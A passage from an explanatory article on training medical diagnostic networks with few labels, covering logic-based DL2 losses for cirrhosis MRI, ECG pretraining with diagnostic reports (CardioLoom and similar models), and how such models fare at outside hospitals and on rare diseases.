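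Training needs slopes, and a rule that is simply true or false has none. DL2, a method for translating logic into losses, replaces each comparison with the amount by which it fails. The requirement $p \ge 0.8$ becomes $\max(0.8 - p, 0)$, which is zero when the requirement holds and grows as $p$ drops below 0.8. An "and" becomes a sum and an "or" becomes a product. Since "if A, then B" means the same as "either A is false or B is true", the whole rule becomes

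$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}} = \max(n - 0.7,\,0)\times\max(0.8 - p,\,0).$$

For a patient with $n = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$, the loss is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, and training lowers the loss by raising $p$. For a patient with $n = 0.6$, the loss is zero whatever the network predicts.

Like a physics loss, this term needs no labels. It also connects the input directly to the diagnosis, which the smartwatch's flow equations did not. But a network that predicts 90% for everybody satisfies the rule, so training also needs labels or further rules. Rules also have exceptions. If one lumpy liver in ten is not cirrhotic, the loss pushes the network towards the wrong answer for that patient. And a network that learns only the rule is no better than a doctor applying it.

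### Nineteen patients with liver scans

In *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) added clinical knowledge to a small network that used several types of MRI to decide whether each of 19 patients had cirrhosis. They did this through the choice of input features, a DL2 loss and adversarial training.

Radiomics, the usual way to get features, uses software to calculate many descriptions of shape and texture from the scan. With so few patients, some of these features will match the diagnosis by chance. If software calculated 1,000 features unrelated to cirrhosis, on average one would have a correlation of about 0.7 or stronger with the diagnosis in 19 people. A doctor who picks a few features known to matter removes most of these chance matches before training starts. Picking features this way was the one step that helped consistently,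 and it doesn't require the network to obey any rule.

In adversarial training, a program searches for small changes to the input that most increase the network's loss, and the network then trains on the changed input. Mertens and colleagues used the clinical rules to guide this search. In the invented example, a patient with $n = 0.68$ and $p = 0.5$ has no rule loss, but a small change to $n = 0.75$ produces one, so the network also learns to respect the rule near its threshold.

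The DL2 loss and the adversarial training each gave small gains, but results varied widely between folds, the groups of patients held out in turn for testing. Such variation is unavoidable with only 19 patients. With five folds, each would contain three or four people, so one changed prediction would move a fold's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. Even a network that classified all 19 correctly could have a true failure rate of 15%, by the same calculation as for the six-patient test. Mertens and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and it is too small to show whether the gains are real.

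Rules can also rule out impossible answers. *Biologically-Constrained Multi-Label Classification with Learnable Domain Knowledge* (Mouadden, Vergé and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks pretrained on images of cells often predict combinations of abnormalities that cannot occur together. Adding biological constraints improved results on three datasets. *Integrating Background Knowledge in Medical Semantic Segmentation with Logic Tensor Networks* (Bergamin, Dimitri and Aiolli, 2025) puts medical rules into the loss of a network that outlines structures in images. Such constraints can remove contradictory answers, but they can't determine which of two possible answers is right.

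### Learning from records that already exist

The main alternative is pretraining, in which a network learns from a large collection without the labels of interest and then adapts to a small labelled set. Sarfati, Bône and colleagues (2023) did this for cirrhosis in *Learning to diagnose cirrhosis from radiological and histological labels*. Because a firm diagnosis requires a tissue sample, they pretrained on a large set of scans with radiologists' opinions and then used a small set with tissue results. The AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.84, and balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.75.

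Electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, suit pretraining well because hospitals have stored millions of them with written reports. *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a network on 2,781,289 ECGs, each with its diagnostic report, from 1,298,359 patients of Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

One network turns the ECG into a list of numbers and another does the same for the report. Training makes the lists similar when the ECG and report belong together and dissimilar when they don't. The standard loss for ECG $i$ is

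$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between ECG $i$ and report $j$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Take $\tau = 0.5$ and three reports. If an ECG has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two, the loss is 0.44. If the similarity to its own report drops to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.04. To keep it low across millions of ECGs, the network has to pick up whatever in the signal corresponds to the words, such as an irregular rhythm.

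Many ECGs have identically worded reports, so Yu and colleagues sampled those ECGs less often. They weighted each ECG by $f^{-0.25}$, where $f$ is the number of ECGs with the same report. If 10,000 ECGs share a report, each gets a tenth of the weight of an ECG with a unique report.

### How many labels pretraining saves

Yu and colleagues then adapted the network to 45 routine ECG diagnoses using a separate group of patients, whom they split into training, validation and test sets. They varied how many of the training patients had labels. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), averaged over the 45 diagnoses. AUPRC is higher when a model finds more of the ill with fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of people who have the condition.

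| Model | Labels from 1% of patients | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardioLoom, pretrained on ECGs and reports | 0.420 | 0.559 | 0.624 |
| DeepECG-SSL, pretrained on ECGs | 0.374 | 0.527 | 0.615 |
| ECG-FM, pretrained on ECGs | 0.367 | 0.515 | 0.608 |
| Same type of network, no pretraining | 0.206 | 0.366 | 0.549 |

With labels from a tenth of the patients, CardioLoom slightly outperformed the network trained on all the labels without pretraining. The reports helped most when labels were scarcest, and CardioLoom's lead over DeepECG-SSL shrank from 0.046 to 0.009 when all labels were used.

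The description "few labels" needs qualifying, though. One per cent of the training patients is roughly 1,600 people, about a hundred times as many as the 15 volunteers in the bioimpedance study. The reports also contained routine ECG diagnoses, so the network had in effect been trained on loose labels from more than a million other patients. The gain from the reports was much smaller for 39 heart-ultrasound findings that an ECG report would not normally mention. The average score on these findings was 0.318, against 0.314 for DeepECG-SSL.

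Other groups also report that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. In *Wearable-Echo-FM*, Oikonomou pretrained a network on single-lead ECGs, the kind a watch can record, and on the text of heart ultrasound reports. With about 1,000 labelled ECGs, it detected a weak left ventricle with an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.548 without pretraining. With all the labels, the AUC was 0.894 with pretraining and 0.884 without. HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026) describes ECG-CLIP, which a Scripps Research team pretrained on 1.7 million ECGs with clinicians' notes. Across three heart diseases, it needed about 91% fewer labels on average to match the next-best model trained on the full dataset. Its advantage over other pretrained ECG networks was clearest with as few as 10 positive examples and generally disappeared as the number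 of labels increased.

### External hospitals and rare diseases

Yu and colleagues tested CardioLoom on nine outside collections. On the seven that had ECG diagnoses, its average AUPRC was 0.425, compared with 0.394 for the network without pretraining. The benefit of pretraining shrank from 0.075 in Shanghai to 0.031 on these collections, though scores from different hospitals aren't directly comparable because AUPRC depends on how common each condition is.

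The other two collections had ultrasound results. For heart failure with a weak left ventricle, Yu and colleagues chose an alarm threshold on the Zhongshan validation patients and used it unchanged elsewhere, as a hospital buying the software might. CardioLoom detected 68% of affected ECGs at its home hospital, 50% at another hospital in Shanghai and 44% at one in Boston. It raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of unaffected ECGs at all three. The network still ranked patients well, but it missed at least half of the cases at both new hospitals.

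Some of the outside patients may have been in the pretraining data. Yu and colleagues started from the weights of DeepECG-SSL, whose developers had pretrained it on ECGs from the Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV. One of the outside collections comes from the same database, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether it shares records with the pretraining data.

Pretraining did least for rare diseases. The Zhongshan test set had 115 ECGs showing cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, but they came from only 11 patients. CardioLoom flagged 57 of them along with 1,220 ECGs from people without the disease, so only 4.5% of its alarms were right. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the share it detects is 22% to 75%. DeepECG-SSL had a slightly higher AUPRC than CardioLoom, 0.108 against 0.095. Giorgio Quer, who led the ECG-CLIP work,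 says that network needs only about a dozen confirmed ECGs to learn a disease. That may be enough to rank ill people above healthy ones, but when one ECG in a thousand shows the disease, a false-alarm rate of 1% still produces about ten false alarms for every real case.

### Networks that learn the hospital

The shortcut problem recurs in a new form with large collections. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. Without using reports, the network learned to match ECGs from the same person and separate those from different people. They then trained a small classifier on Boston labels and tested it elsewhere.

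| Task | Test location | Mixed batches | One hospital group per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle, AUC | Boston | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| Weak left ventricle, AUC | Shanghai | 0.581 | 0.965 |
| Weak left ventricle, AUC | UK Biobank | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| Sex, AUC | Brazil | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| Age, average error in years | Brazil | 24.2 | 8.0 |

The difference is in the batches, the small groups of ECGs that the network compares at each training step. When a batch mixes patients from Boston and Shanghai, the network can separate many of them by traces of the recording equipment or the local population. Those traces don't help if all the patients in a batch come from one source, so the network has to find differences between the people. With single-source batches, results on Shanghai and Brazil recovered almost completely.

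The pretraining data included ECGs from Shanghai and Brazil but none from UK Biobank, a large British research collection, yet the original network did well on UK Biobank. A plausible reason is that pretraining led the network to separate Shanghai's ECGs from Boston's, so a classifier trained only on Boston's labels couldn't classify them correctly. Pretraining on a hospital's unlabelled records therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will work there. *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation*, which introduced DeepECG-SSL, reports much smaller losses, with AUC falling by 0.02 to 0.05 across ten outside datasets.

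### What each remedy requires

A physics loss requires a law that connects the network's input to the quantity it predicts. A logic-based loss requires a rule that holds for nearly every patient and can be stated by doctors in terms of measurable features. Pretraining requires records of the same type from very many people, and what the network learns from them must be relevant to the diagnosis.

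Researchers can combine clinical rules and pretraining when one alone falls short. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Jacob, Sharma and Rueckert (2025) had heart MRI scans and reports from only 965 patients, too few for the usual pretraining on images and text, so they added medical knowledge and synthetic data to train a network to detect scars. *CLEF* (2025) uses validated clinical risk scores to guide pretraining on ECGs, so the scores help even though they predict outcomes imperfectly, and they don't determine any patient's diagnosis.

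For cirrhosis, doctors have usable signs and hospitals have many scans without tissue results, so both clinical rules and pretraining are possible. There is much less to work with for predicting response to antipsychotics, where 217 measurements from more than a thousand patients did not yield a dependable pattern. Pretraining on more records of the same kind would probably not help if those records lack the information that determines who recovers. Collecting data on social circumstances, or on symptoms over time, as Chekroud and colleagues suggest, addresses that problem more directly.
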